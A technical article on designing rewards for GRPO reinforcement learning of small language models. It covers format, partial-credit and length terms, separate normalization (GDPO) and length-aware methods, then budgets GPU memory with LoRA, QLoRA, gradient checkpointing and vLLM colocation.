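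Dr. GRPO needs two settings. `loss_type="dr_grpo"` divides by the maximum length, and `scale_rewards=False` removes the division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's recipe for reproducing Dr. GRPO includes only the first, so a user who copies it and leaves reward scaling at its default removes the length bias but not the difficulty bias.

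## Combining correctness, partial credit, format and length into one reward

Developers often add other terms to the right-or-wrong reward. Partial credit lets the policy learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, a format reward makes the final answer easier to find, and a length penalty saves tokens. Each added term also gives the policy a way to raise its score without solving more problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make even a small term count as much as correctness.

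### A popular reward with five parts

Unsloth's *Tutorial* trains models on GSM8K with five reward functions by the developer Will Brown. Hugging Face's *Practical Exercise* uses the same five on Gemma 3 1B and includes their code. The prompt specifies a format with the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another, with each tag on its own line. TRL adds up the five scores.

| Function | Reward | Condition |
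|---|---|---|
| correctness | 2.0 | the extracted answer is identical to the key |
| integer | 0.5 | the extracted answer consists only of digits |
| strict format | 0.5 | the response has the prompted layout, line breaks included |
| soft format | 0.5 | the tags come in the right order |
| tag count | up to 0.5 | 0.125 for each tag that appears once, minus 0.001 per character after the last tag |

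The highest possible score is 3.5, not the apparent 4.0, because no response can satisfy both format functions. The strict pattern requires a line break right after the opening tag. The soft pattern requires the reasoning to start and end on the same line as that tag, because a dot in a Python search pattern doesn't match line breaks by default, and this code keeps that default. For the same reason, reasoning that runs over several lines matches neither pattern.

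The tag counter has a different fault. It looks for trailing text by splitting the response at the closing answer tag *followed by a line break*. If the response ends at the tag itself, the split finds nothing, and the code deducts 0.001 for every character in the whole response. Working through the code by hand for a question whose answer is 72 gives these totals:

| Response | Correctness and integer | Format | Tag count | Total |
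|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct, one line of reasoning, final line break | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| correct, several lines of reasoning, final line break | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| correct, several lines, 600 characters, no final line break | 2.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| the bare number 72, no tags | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| wrong whole number, laid out as in the first row | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The bare number passes because the extraction code returns the whole response when it finds no answer tag. The bare number also scores higher than a worked solution without a final line break, so the reward can favor skipping the reasoning.

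Unsloth calls these functions quite effective but gives no comparison. In its tutorial, it also refers readers whose model isn't learning to other notebooks, which it says have a much better reward function. Anyone who copies the five functions should at least let the regex dot match line breaks, strip trailing whitespace from the response, and replace the three format functions with one tolerant check.

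### Why the size of a small bonus hardly matters

The correctness function gives four times as much reward as any other, but this makes correctness the priority only in groups that contain both correct and wrong answers.

Suppose all five answers in a group are wrong, but three of them follow the format and earn 0.1 each for it. The average reward is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.049, so the three formatted answers get an advantage of +0.82 and the other two get −1.22. The advantages would be the same if those three answers had been correct and earned 1 each.

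The size of the bonus cancels out. If a share $q$ of the answers earns a bonus $b$ and nothing else distinguishes them, the advantage of a formatted answer is

$$\frac{b - bq}{b\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

Lowering the format bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore changes almost nothing in a group with no correct answers. The bonus has only a small effect in a group that mixes correct and wrong answers. If one answer is correct and formatted, two are wrong and formatted, and two are wrong and unformatted, the advantages are +1.99, −0.38 and −0.62. The gap between formatted and unformatted wrong answers is 0.24, compared with 2.04 when no answer in the group was correct.

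At a pass rate of 5%, about 77% of groups of five answers contain no correct one, so the model can learn only the format from most of the early updates. This fits Unsloth's remark that GRPO tends by default to learn just the formatting. Unsloth's advanced notebook counters this with a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

A format bonus stops having an effect once every answer follows the format. But answers keep differing in length and in how close they are numerically to the correct value, so a term that rewards either can keep affecting updates until the end of the run.

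The designer can change how the format term combines with correctness. In the table, $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and $f$ is 1 for a formatted one. Each cell gives the advantages of the three formatted answers and the two unformatted ones.

| Reward | All five wrong | All five correct |
|---|---|---|
| bonus: $c + 0.1f$ | +0.82, −1.22 | +0.82, −1.22 |
| floor: the larger of $c$ and $0.1f$ | +0.82, −1.22 | 0, 0 |
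| format credit only for correct answers: $c + 0.1cf$ | 0, 0 | +0.82, −1.22 |
| separate normalization, format weight 0.1 | +0.08, −0.12 | +0.08, −0.12 |

A floor only stops format from reordering correct answers, so it doesn't solve the problem in a group of failures. Giving format credit only to correct answers does solve it, but lets format reorder those answers, so this approach suits hard problems better. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a summary of another chapter by Raschka, also warns that a strong format reward may distract from correctness, and suggests weighting it carefully or making it conditional. Because of the cancellation above, weighting alone won't help in uniform groups.

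Conditional credit gives almost no signal to a model that rarely uses the required format, because the verifier can't find its answers to mark them correct. A short round of SFT on correctly formatted answers solves this without changing the reward.

### Normalizing each reward separately

The last row of the table comes from a method that a team at NVIDIA introduced. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, compute a separate advantage for every reward before they combine them. For answer $i$ and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ with weights $w_k$,

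$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. A second step subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards. A format weight of 0.1 then means a tenth of the weight of correctness in every group, whether or not the group contains a correct answer.

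GDPO also preserves distinctions that GRPO loses. When two rollouts are each scored right or wrong on two criteria and one satisfies neither, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 whether the better rollout satisfies one criterion or both. GDPO gives the better rollout +1.41 if it satisfies both.

GDPO doesn't distinguish every combination of rewards. With equal weights, it gives zero advantage to every rollout in a group of three where two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, because the two sets of normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues write that the advantages in this example are non-zero. If the rewards are correctness and format, a group containing only correct but unformatted answers and wrong but formatted ones would produce no update with equal weights, so correctness needs the larger weight.

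The best-supported results are for tool calling, where a model must call the right program with the right parameters in a required format. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct five times with each method, for 100 steps with four rollouts per question.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| none | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
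| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

A 3B model gained less, 1.7 points of accuracy and 0.6 points of format over GRPO.

The third row shows a risk of using Dr. GRPO. Leaving out the division stops small terms from being amplified, so the advantages in the group of five wrong answers would be only +0.04 and −0.06. But here it also left the model unable to follow the format at all. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. A simpler explanation is that their correctness reward had a wider range (−3 to 3) than their format reward (0 to 1). *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, notes that the reward with the widest spread can dominate a sum. With the division, format could at least determine the advantages in groups where correctness was tied. No experiment in *GDPO* tests this explanation, but putting all rewards on the same scale before choosing weights is a simple precaution.

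### Partial credit when exact answers are rare

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested whether partial credit helps a very small model that rarely finds the exact answer. At Leiden University, they trained Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require two to four linked facts. Only the reward differed between runs:

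- **Exact match** gives 1 if the answer is identical to an accepted one after minor clean-up, and 0 otherwise.
- **F1** measures word overlap, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the accepted answer is "Barack Obama", the answer "President Barack Obama" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so it earns 0.8.
- **F1 with a floor** gives 0.1 to an answer with no overlap if its format is valid.

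The models were trained on one dataset, MuSiQue, with three random seeds per reward, and tested on seven test sets totaling 51,713 questions. Each score is the share of exact matches, averaged over the seven test sets. The untrained model scored 0.092.

| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with a floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
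| exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

Each score comes from the best checkpoint in the first 180 steps, the longest stretch that all nine runs completed. The exact-match reward came last with every seed, even though the test scored answers by exact match. It also came last on average when Jayadas and colleagues scored the answers by word overlap or by a more lenient criterion.

Exact match coming last three times out of three is weaker evidence than it may seem. If the reward made no difference, a reward named in advance would come last all three times with probability 1 in 27 (0.037), and the probability that any one of the three rewards would do so is 1 in 9 (0.111). Jayadas and colleagues had singled out exact match as the standard reward to test, but had not registered a prediction that it would lose.

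Training length matters too. Only the runs with seed 44 covered a full pass through the data. In those runs, exact match recovered to 0.318, above F1 with a floor (0.309) but below plain F1 (0.352), so exact match may just start slowly. The team also chose each run's best checkpoint, out of 18 to 31, on the same questions used for the final score. This inflates all the scores, perhaps unequally, and the team considers only the 6.9-point gap between F1 and exact match with seed 44 clearly larger than this inflation.

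The team suggests that the cause was too little variation in reward within groups. At the start of training, between 4.5 and 4.8% of rollouts were exact matches. If every question had that pass rate, about 79% of groups of five would contain no exact match. The true share would be higher, because the successes cluster on the easier questions. Groups of 16 would lower the 79% to about 47%, so the team acknowledges that a larger group might have helped as much as a different reward. The exact-match runs had the smallest gradients with every seed, which is consistent with the explanation, but the team did not record how many groups had the same reward for every rollout.

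The two F1 rewards were too close to rank. The version with the floor scored higher with two seeds and lower with the third, by about one point each time. The floor also made the training reward misleading. With seed 44, it produced the highest training reward of the three reward functions but the lowest rate of exact matches in training, because it gave credit for well-formatted wrong answers. A run with several reward terms should therefore log correctness separately.

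An F1 reward can also fail. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of search models with at least 3 billion parameters in which plain F1 did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving a final answer. F1 did better than exact match once a penalty for not answering was added. Another study, with a 7B model and one seed, found F1 better even without the penalty.

### GSM8K experiments in which simpler rewards won

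Two small experiments on grade-school mathematics gave the opposite result. In *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, a bachelor's thesis from Groningen, Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions with six rollouts per question. Every reward was zero if the answer didn't follow the format. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Reward | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | correctness 0.8, format 0.2 | 48.4% |
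| with length and repetition | correctness 0.8, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05 | 22.8% |
| with step markers as well | correctness 0.7, format 0.05, length 0.1, repetition 0.05, markers 0.1 | 29.9% |

The minimal reward gives 0.2 to a well-formatted wrong answer, so it isn't quite binary. But nearly every answer followed the format by the end of training, and rewards of 1.0 and 0.2 produce the same normalized advantages as 1 and 0.

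Pradipta concludes that simple rewards work better than complex ones. The formula for the length term points to a narrower conclusion. With $p$ as the answer's length divided by 500 tokens, up to a maximum of 1, the term is

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\cos \pi p) & \text{if correct} \\ -0.1 - \tfrac{2}{5}(1+\cos \pi p) & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

A correct answer's score rises from 0.8 to 1.8 as it gets longer, and a wrong answer's rises from −0.9 to −0.1, so padding always raises the score. After weighting, padding adds at most 0.08 to a wrong answer's reward. But in a group where every answer is wrong and well formatted, length and repetition are the main differences left, and normalization scales them up to full size. Three of the five runs with the second reward collapsed, and answers trained with that reward averaged 412 tokens, compared with 287 for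 the minimal reward. These results are good evidence against rewarding length, but they provide little evidence about partial credit for nearly correct answers, which none of the three rewards gave.

Some of the thesis's numbers also need caution. Pradipta reports that nearly all answers under the third reward contained step markers, and that answers with markers were correct about half the time. These claims can't both be true if overall accuracy was 29.9%. In Steringa's thesis, the same base model, given only the question, scored 65.3% on a small GSM8K sample before any training. Pradipta's prompt or settings may therefore have lowered accuracy under all three rewards.

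Tripathy's *Binary Beats Tiered* tested partial credit using Qwen2.5-0.5B on a free Colab GPU. The binary reward was 1 or 0. The tiered reward gave 8.0 for a correct answer in the right format, 3.2 for a correct answer in the wrong format, and up to 2.8 for a wrong answer in the right format, depending on how close the number was. If the answer is 72, a correctly formatted 70 earns 2.77, almost as much as 72 in the wrong format.

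Scores rose from 25.8% to 35.9% with the binary reward and from 25.2% to 33.2% with the tiered reward. Each reward was run only once, and the final scores differ by 18 questions out of 660. When Tripathy later repeated one configuration with three seeds, the results ranged from 36.1% to 40.0%, which is wider than the gap between the two rewards. The experiment gives no reason to add a reward for numerical closeness, but it doesn't show that binary rewards are better.

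Numerical closeness to the correct answer is also a doubtful measure of progress in arithmetic. A student who forgets to double a number at the last step has almost solved the problem but gets half the correct answer, while a lucky guess may miss by only one. Unsloth's advanced notebook still rewards closeness, on the grounds that 9 is a better answer than 3 when the correct answer is 10.

### The starting pass rate as a possible explanation

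The experiments differ partly in how often the model succeeded before training. The values in the last column below are lower bounds because they are calculated as if all problems were equally hard.

| Experiment | Starting pass rate | Group size | Groups with no correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayadas and colleagues | about 4.7% | 5 | 79% |
| Pradipta | about 20% | 6 | 26% |
| Tripathy | about 25% | 8 or 16 | 10% or 1% |

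Pradipta's starting rate is an estimate based on the remark that the second reward, at 22.8%, barely improved on the untrained model. Tripathy doesn't give the group size for this comparison, so the table uses the two sizes from a later test.

One simple explanation is that when correct answers are rare, partial credit provides a training signal in groups that would otherwise have none. When correct answers are more common, the binary reward already provides a signal in most groups, and extra terms mainly add ways to earn reward without being right.

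This is an inference, and no study here tested it by varying only the starting pass rate. The tasks also differ, since word overlap is a reasonable sign that a search is getting close, while numerical distance often isn't. The larger search models that Jayadas and colleagues cite don't fit neatly either, because F1 was the better reward at 7B but the worse one in the study that started at 3B. A direct test would take little compute. It could split one problem set into an easy half and a hard half, then train with each reward on each half.

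For mathematics on a small budget, the binary reward is a better starting point than partial credit, provided the problems have pass rates between 20 and 80%. If nearly every attempt fails, it is better to try easier problems, an improved prompt or a round of SFT before partial credit, because these don't change what counts as success. Partial credit makes more sense for tasks with a natural measure of progress, such as the share of hidden tests a program passes.

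### Token limits and length penalties

Every run has a length penalty even if the reward function doesn't mention length. Training code stops each rollout at a token limit, and an answer that hasn't appeared by then normally earns zero. The expected reward is therefore

$$P(\text{finishes within the limit}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finishes}).$$

Suppose a careful method is right 80% of the time when it finishes, but hits the length limit in 40% of attempts, which score zero. Its expected reward is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A hastier method that always finishes and is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of 0.60, so training favors it.

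In the search experiments, 62 to 68% of rollouts reached the limit of 8,192 tokens at the start of training. By the end, this had fallen to about 1% with the two F1 rewards, although neither includes a length term, but was still 10 to 36% with exact match. Jayadas and colleagues suggest that the policy has little incentive to finish when a finished wrong answer and an unfinished one both earn zero. Unfinished answers also account for most of exact match's lower score. On the multi-step test questions, 22.8% of its attempts ended without a usable answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with a floor. Among attempts that finished after two searches, exact match was slightly more accurate than either F1 reward. The evidence is correlational, and the team did not try other limits.

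TRL and Unsloth have a setting, `mask_truncated_completions`, that leaves unfinished answers out of the loss. This removes the hidden penalty, but if most rollouts hit the limit, it also discards most of the computation. In that case, it is better to raise the limit or choose a model that gives shorter answers.

DAPO replaces the sudden loss at the limit with a gradual one. It adds this term to the correctness reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length, $L$ the limit and $B$ a buffer before it:

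$$r_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L - B \\ \dfrac{(L-B)-|y|}{B} & \text{if } L-B < |y| \le L \\ -1 & \text{if } |y| > L. \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 2,048 tokens and a buffer of 512, answers of up to 1,536 tokens lose nothing, and one of 1,792 tokens loses 0.5. The penalty therefore starts before answers are long enough to be cut off, and most answers are too short to incur it.

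Kimi k1.5 compares lengths within the group. For an answer of length $\ell_i$, its developers computed

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths for the same problem. A correct answer earns $\lambda_i$, between +0.5 and −0.5. A wrong answer earns $\lambda_i$ only if it is negative, so brevity never improves a wrong answer's score but excess length reduces it. The developers left this term out at the start of training, because it slowed learning early on.

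L1, a method that Aggarwal and Welleck published in 2025, gives the model a length to aim for. The prompt states a target of $n$ tokens, and the reward is

$$r(y) = c - \alpha\,\big|n - |y|\big|,$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3. Because the target varies from prompt to prompt, the user can choose how long the trained model should think. A second version treats the target as a maximum instead.

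The most obvious penalty gives a correct answer $1 - \gamma|y|$ and a wrong one 0. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, identify two faults in it. If $n$ of $G$ answers are correct and their average length is $\bar L$, a correct answer's advantage before division by the standard deviation is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{n}{G}\Big) - \gamma\Big(|y| - \frac{n}{G}\bar L\Big).$$

The formula compares lengths with $\frac{n}{G}\bar L$ instead of $\bar L$. If two of eight answers are correct and average 2,000 tokens, it compares them with 500 tokens and penalizes even a correct answer of 1,500 tokens as too long. The other fault is that $\gamma$ is the same for every problem, although hard problems need longer answers. With $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens scores below a wrong one.

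The paper's own method, DDCA, compares lengths only among the correct answers. It converts each length into a standard score, maps that to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, and subtracts the average value for the other correct answers. It then multiplies the result by the group's pass rate, so length has little effect on hard problems. For example, if four of eight answers are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 1,500, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, and the penalty strength is 0.3, the correct answers get advantages of 0.63, 0.57, 0.57 and 0.51. All four wrong answers get −0.57, whatever their length.

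Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5B reasoning models on 2,470 competition problems with eight rollouts each. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | R1-Distill-1.5B accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR-1.5B accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| correctness only | 68.1% | 6,061 | 72.5% | 4,182 |
| linear penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 68.3% | 2,981 |
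| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 | 72.2% | 3,095 |

DDCA cut token use almost as much as the linear penalty did and kept the accuracy of training on correctness alone. The 60% reduction on GSM8K in the abstract applies only to DeepScaleR; the reduction for the other model was 28%. Peng and colleagues report no repeated runs, so accuracy differences of less than a point could be noise, but the linear penalty's losses of about four points are less likely to be. On GSM8K, the linear penalty shortened DeepScaleR's answers to 224 tokens and lowered its accuracy from 86.9% to 77.2%.

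The *GDPO* experiments also support rewarding brevity only in correct answers. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 7B model with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, and tested it on AIME 2024.

| Length reward | Method | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| for any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
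| for any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| for correct answers only | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| for correct answers only | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When every short answer earned the length reward, smaller models of the same kind learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while their correctness fell. Lowering the reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the result, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. Making the reward conditional worked better than changing its weight. Only the last combination beat the untrained model on AIME, and each row comes from a single run.

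On a small GPU, a sensible first run has no explicit length term and a token limit that most correct answers fit into. If answers later get longer without becoming more accurate, the designer can add a length term that applies only to correct answers.

### Rewards for reasoning steps and language

All the rewards so far score a finished answer. A process reward scores each step, so a solution with nine good steps and one mistake doesn't receive the same advantage on every token. This would help most with long solutions, but it requires a way to judge each step. DeepSeek tried process rewards and abandoned them because it is hard to define a step, hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and easy for the policy to exploit a neural network judge. For search tasks, some researchers reward each search by how much useful information it returns.

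Counting phrases is a poor way to reward reasoning. Pradipta's third reward gave credit for expressions such as "Step 1" and "Next", and nearly every answer contained them. With the minimal reward, which gave no credit for these expressions, 64.9% of answers still used them, and accuracy was 18 points higher.

DeepSeek also used a language-consistency reward for R1, because R1-Zero often mixed languages in its reasoning. This reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language, and DeepSeek added it directly to the correctness reward. Accuracy dropped slightly, but DeepSeek accepted the loss to make the reasoning more readable. A home user whose model stays in one language doesn't need this term.

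## Fitting the run into limited memory and time

The token limit shapes the reward and strongly affects whether a run fits on the GPU. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 3 GB in 16-bit precision, but training it with GRPO can need about 120 GB if nothing is done to save memory. LoRA and a few other changes reduce that to about 13 GB. After that, the main constraint is usually time, much of which is spent generating answers.

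### Where the memory goes

Training with the Adam optimizer in mixed precision takes about 16 bytes per parameter. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each. The optimizer also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weight (4 bytes) and two running averages computed from past gradients (8 bytes). For 1.5 billion parameters, that comes to 24 GB.

Training with a small learning rate requires the 32-bit copy of the weights. Near 0.02, neighboring values in bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, are about 0.00012 apart. At TRL's default learning rate of $10^{-6}$, one Adam step changes a weight by roughly 0.000001, so a 16-bit weight would round back to its old value every time. The 32-bit copy accumulates these steps until their sum is large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

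Some runs don't keep a 32-bit copy of the weights. *Training Math Reasoning Models with GRPO on Lambda Cloud with 2xH100s* logged only 9.45 GB on the training GPU after an optimizer step for a 1.5B model. That is a little over 6 bytes per parameter, which is consistent with keeping the weights and both of the optimizer's averages in 16-bit precision. This saves a lot of memory, but rounding probably erased many of the updates to the larger weights.

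Generation needs memory too. For every token so far, each layer stores a key and a value vector, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. The published configuration of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers with two key-value heads of 128 numbers each. In 16-bit precision, this attention cache takes

$$2 \times 28 \times 2 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 28{,}672 \text{ bytes per token.}$$

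For 64 answers of 2,048 tokens, that is 3.8 GB. The same answers would take 17 GB with the dimensions Unsloth gives for Llama 3.1 8B, largely because that model has more key-value heads.

The trainer also has to keep the logits in memory, one score for every vocabulary entry at every position. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, so 16 answers of 2,048 tokens (32,768 tokens in all) produce about 5 billion scores, or 20 GB in 32-bit precision.

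| Use | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| weights, gradients and optimizer | 1.5 billion × 16 bytes | 24 GB |
| reference model | 1.5 billion × 2 bytes | 3 GB |
| copy for generation | 1.5 billion × 2 bytes | 3 GB |
| attention cache, 64 answers | 131,072 × 28,672 bytes | 3.8 GB |
| activations, 16 answers | 32,768 × 2.0 MB | 66 GB |
| logits, 16 answers | 32,768 × 151,936 × 4 bytes | 20 GB |

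Activations are the intermediate results that the backward pass needs to compute gradients. The 66 GB includes only the four widest tensors in each layer, so the true figure is higher. Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens* identifies these four as the largest. The backward pass can also add a gradient as large as the logits.

### Activations and logits

Gradient checkpointing saves the most memory. The trainer keeps only the input to each layer and recomputes everything else when the backward pass reaches that layer. For the 32,768 tokens above, the saved inputs take 2.8 GB and the layer being recomputed takes about 2.4 GB, compared with 66 GB without checkpointing. The recomputation amounts to a second forward pass, which adds about a third to the computation in full training. TRL turns checkpointing on by default, according to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*.

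The trainer can also move the saved inputs to the computer's main memory. In Hugging Face's test on Qwen3-4B, this lowered peak GPU memory from 59.9 to 48.8 GB for a sequence of 96,000 tokens. It made no difference for sequences below 48,000 tokens, so it doesn't help runs with short answers.

The logits take less memory if the trainer processes fewer answers at a time. One answer of 2,048 tokens needs 1.2 GB of logits instead of 20 GB, and the trainer can add up the gradients from 64 passes before it changes the weights. This produces the same update, provided the code averages over the tokens of the whole batch. Training takes somewhat longer if a single answer is too little work to keep the GPU busy.

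For longer answers, the trainer can also split the loss calculation. The loss at one position doesn't depend on the logits at any other, so the code can compute the logits for a few hundred positions, calculate the loss, discard the logits, and recompute them in the backward pass. With 256 positions at a time, the logits take about 0.16 GB however long the answer is. With this method, Hugging Face could train Qwen3-4B on sequences of up to 160,000 tokens on one 80 GB card, up from 32,000.

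That test used supervised training, where TRL splits the loss by default. For GRPO, the user has to set `use_liger_kernel=True`, which replaces parts of the model and the loss with code that uses less memory. Hugging Face's *Speeding Up Training* says these kernels can reduce memory use by 60%, but the saving depends on how much of the memory the logits were taking up. Prime Intellect's *Memory Usage* lists equivalent settings for another library.

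Unsloth splits the loss automatically. According to the vendor's own guide, GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B with eight answers of 20,000 tokens takes 54.3 GB, compared with 510.8 GB for a "standard" implementation. That baseline is weak because it holds two copies of the logits for all eight answers at once, which takes 78.3 GB. Unsloth uses an eighth of that, 9.8 GB, but a TRL user can get the same reduction by processing one answer at a time. The 54.3 GB also includes the attention cache for only one answer, and Unsloth notes that the cache for all eight would need 20 GB.

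The logits for four sequences of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000 take 16.8 GB in 32-bit precision, which Unsloth uses for this step. Unsloth's *Reinforcement Learning GRPO with 7x Longer Context* gives a figure of about 3.3 GB, but its formula leaves out the number of bytes per logit. The method still works, because splitting the calculation 16 ways reduces the 16.8 GB to about 1 GB.

### Training a small adapter

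LoRA removes most of the 24 GB for weights, gradients and the optimizer. It freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds to $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the number of rows in $A$ and columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. One of the large matrices in Qwen2.5-1.5B has 13.8 million entries, while its adapter at rank 32 has about 336,000. Adapters on all the layers' weight matrices have 36.9 million parameters in total, or 2.4% of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the adapters take 0.6 GB, and the frozen weights take 3 GB in 16-bit precision.

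The reference model then needs no separate memory. $B$ starts at zero, so the policy begins identical to the frozen model, and switching the adapter off at any time restores that starting model. If an earlier SFT stage also used an adapter, its weights must be merged into the model first, or switching off the adapter may restore the model from before SFT.

LoRA also saves some computation. A training pass has three parts that use about equal compute: the forward pass, the gradients for the activations and the gradients for the weights. LoRA skips almost all of the third part, which is consistent with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, where LoRA uses about 67% of the compute of full fine-tuning. Generation takes as long as it does with full fine-tuning.

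The evidence that such a small adapter is enough comes mainly from Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. The paper found that LoRA performed as well as full training in reinforcement learning at ranks as low as 1, and Hugging Face's guide shows how to reproduce its work. The lab had expected this result because the reward supplies so little information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, so 300 steps with 64 answers each supply at most 19,200 bits, or 2.4 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has more than a million parameters, which is ample room for that.

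The argument puts an upper limit on how much the rewards can teach, but it doesn't show that a low-rank change to the weights can express what the policy needs to learn, so the experiments are better evidence. Neither covers training with a richer signal, such as on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores every token. kalomaze writes in *RL Learning with LoRA* that some SFT datasets contain too much new information for LoRA to absorb well. A developer who distills first and then runs RLVR may therefore need a larger adapter, or full fine-tuning, for the distillation stage only.

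Raising the rank can even do harm. *Structure Over Scale*, an ICML paper, describes a sweep over ranks under GRPO. At moderate batch sizes, the policy collapsed abruptly and never recovered once the rank passed a threshold. Neither result supports applying the comment in Unsloth's example code, "Larger rank = smarter, but slower", to reinforcement learning.

Some collapses at high rank may come from raising the scale $\alpha$ along with the rank $r$. Thinking Machines Lab explains that dividing $\alpha$ by $r$ makes the best learning rate nearly independent of the rank. Raising them together cancels this division, so the same learning rate changes the model more at each step. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed when changing the rank is safer.

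Where the adapters go matters more than their size. The lab found that adapters on the attention layers alone did worse, even when a higher rank gave them the same number of parameters. TRL users can easily choose this setup by accident, because `LoraConfig()` without arguments, as in Hugging Face's memory guide, adapts only two attention matrices per layer in a Qwen2.5 model. Setting `target_modules="all-linear"` also adapts the MLP layers and the other attention matrices. Adapters usually need a learning rate about ten times that of full training, so TRL's default of $10^{-6}$ is probably too low for them.

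### Quantized weights, shorter answers and no KL term

LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, so the trainer can store them in 4 bits each instead of 16, which is called QLoRA. Each small block of weights shares a scale factor, and a layer converts its weights back to 16-bit numbers whenever it uses them. The conversion takes extra time. Rounding also slightly changes the starting model, so pass rates should come from the quantized model.

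Quantization matters more for larger models. The weights of a 1.5B model shrink only from 3 GB to about 1.2 GB, because the vocabulary embeddings usually stay in 16-bit precision. The weights of an 8B model shrink from 16 GB to about 6 GB, which determines whether the model fits on a consumer card.

Unsloth's rule of thumb for QLoRA is 1 GB of memory per billion parameters, but its guide also gives 5 GB as the minimum for models of up to 1.5B parameters. For small models, 5 GB is more realistic because the cache, logits and activations don't shrink with the weights. Unsloth also says that LoRA with 16-bit weights takes at least four times as much memory as QLoRA, which is true of the weights but too high for the whole run.

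Newer GPUs can also calculate in 8-bit precision (FP8). Unsloth claims in its November 2025 release notes that this makes reinforcement learning 1.4 times faster and uses 60% less memory. Going from 16 to 8 bits can save at most half the memory, so the 60% must include other savings.

Shorter answers reduce the cache, activations and logits in proportion, and they take less time to generate. Lowering the answer limit from 2,048 to 1,024 tokens halves the cache to 1.9 GB. But a limit that cuts off correct answers changes what the model learns from the reward, so the other savings should come first. TRL's default limit is 256 tokens, which is too short for most reasoning and easy to overlook.

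Dropping the KL penalty, as TRL does by default, saves the 3 GB the reference model would take up in full training. With LoRA, it saves only the forward pass that computes the reference model's probabilities.

With gradient checkpointing, LoRA at rank 32 and one answer processed at a time, training the 1.5B model takes about 6.4 GB: 3.6 GB for the weights and adapter, 2.5 GB for the logits and their gradient, and 0.3 GB for activations. Generation takes another 6.8 GB for its copy of the weights and the cache for 64 answers. The real total will be somewhat higher than 13.2 GB, because both programs need working space and memory becomes fragmented. Hugging Face describes a run that needs 63.6 GB and still fails on an 80 GB card until the user changes how PyTorch allocates memory.

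### Sharing one GPU

The trainer and the generation engine can share a GPU because they take turns using it. TRL calls this colocate mode, and it is the default when vLLM is on. The setting `vllm_gpu_memory_utilization` reserves a share of the card's memory for vLLM, 0.3 by default. On a 24 GB card that is 7.2 GB, which holds the 1.5B model's weights and just about the full cache for 64 answers. On a 16 GB card, the same share leaves at most 1.8 GB for the cache, enough for about 30 full-length answers. vLLM then starts the remaining answers as space becomes free, so the step takes longer but doesn't fail.

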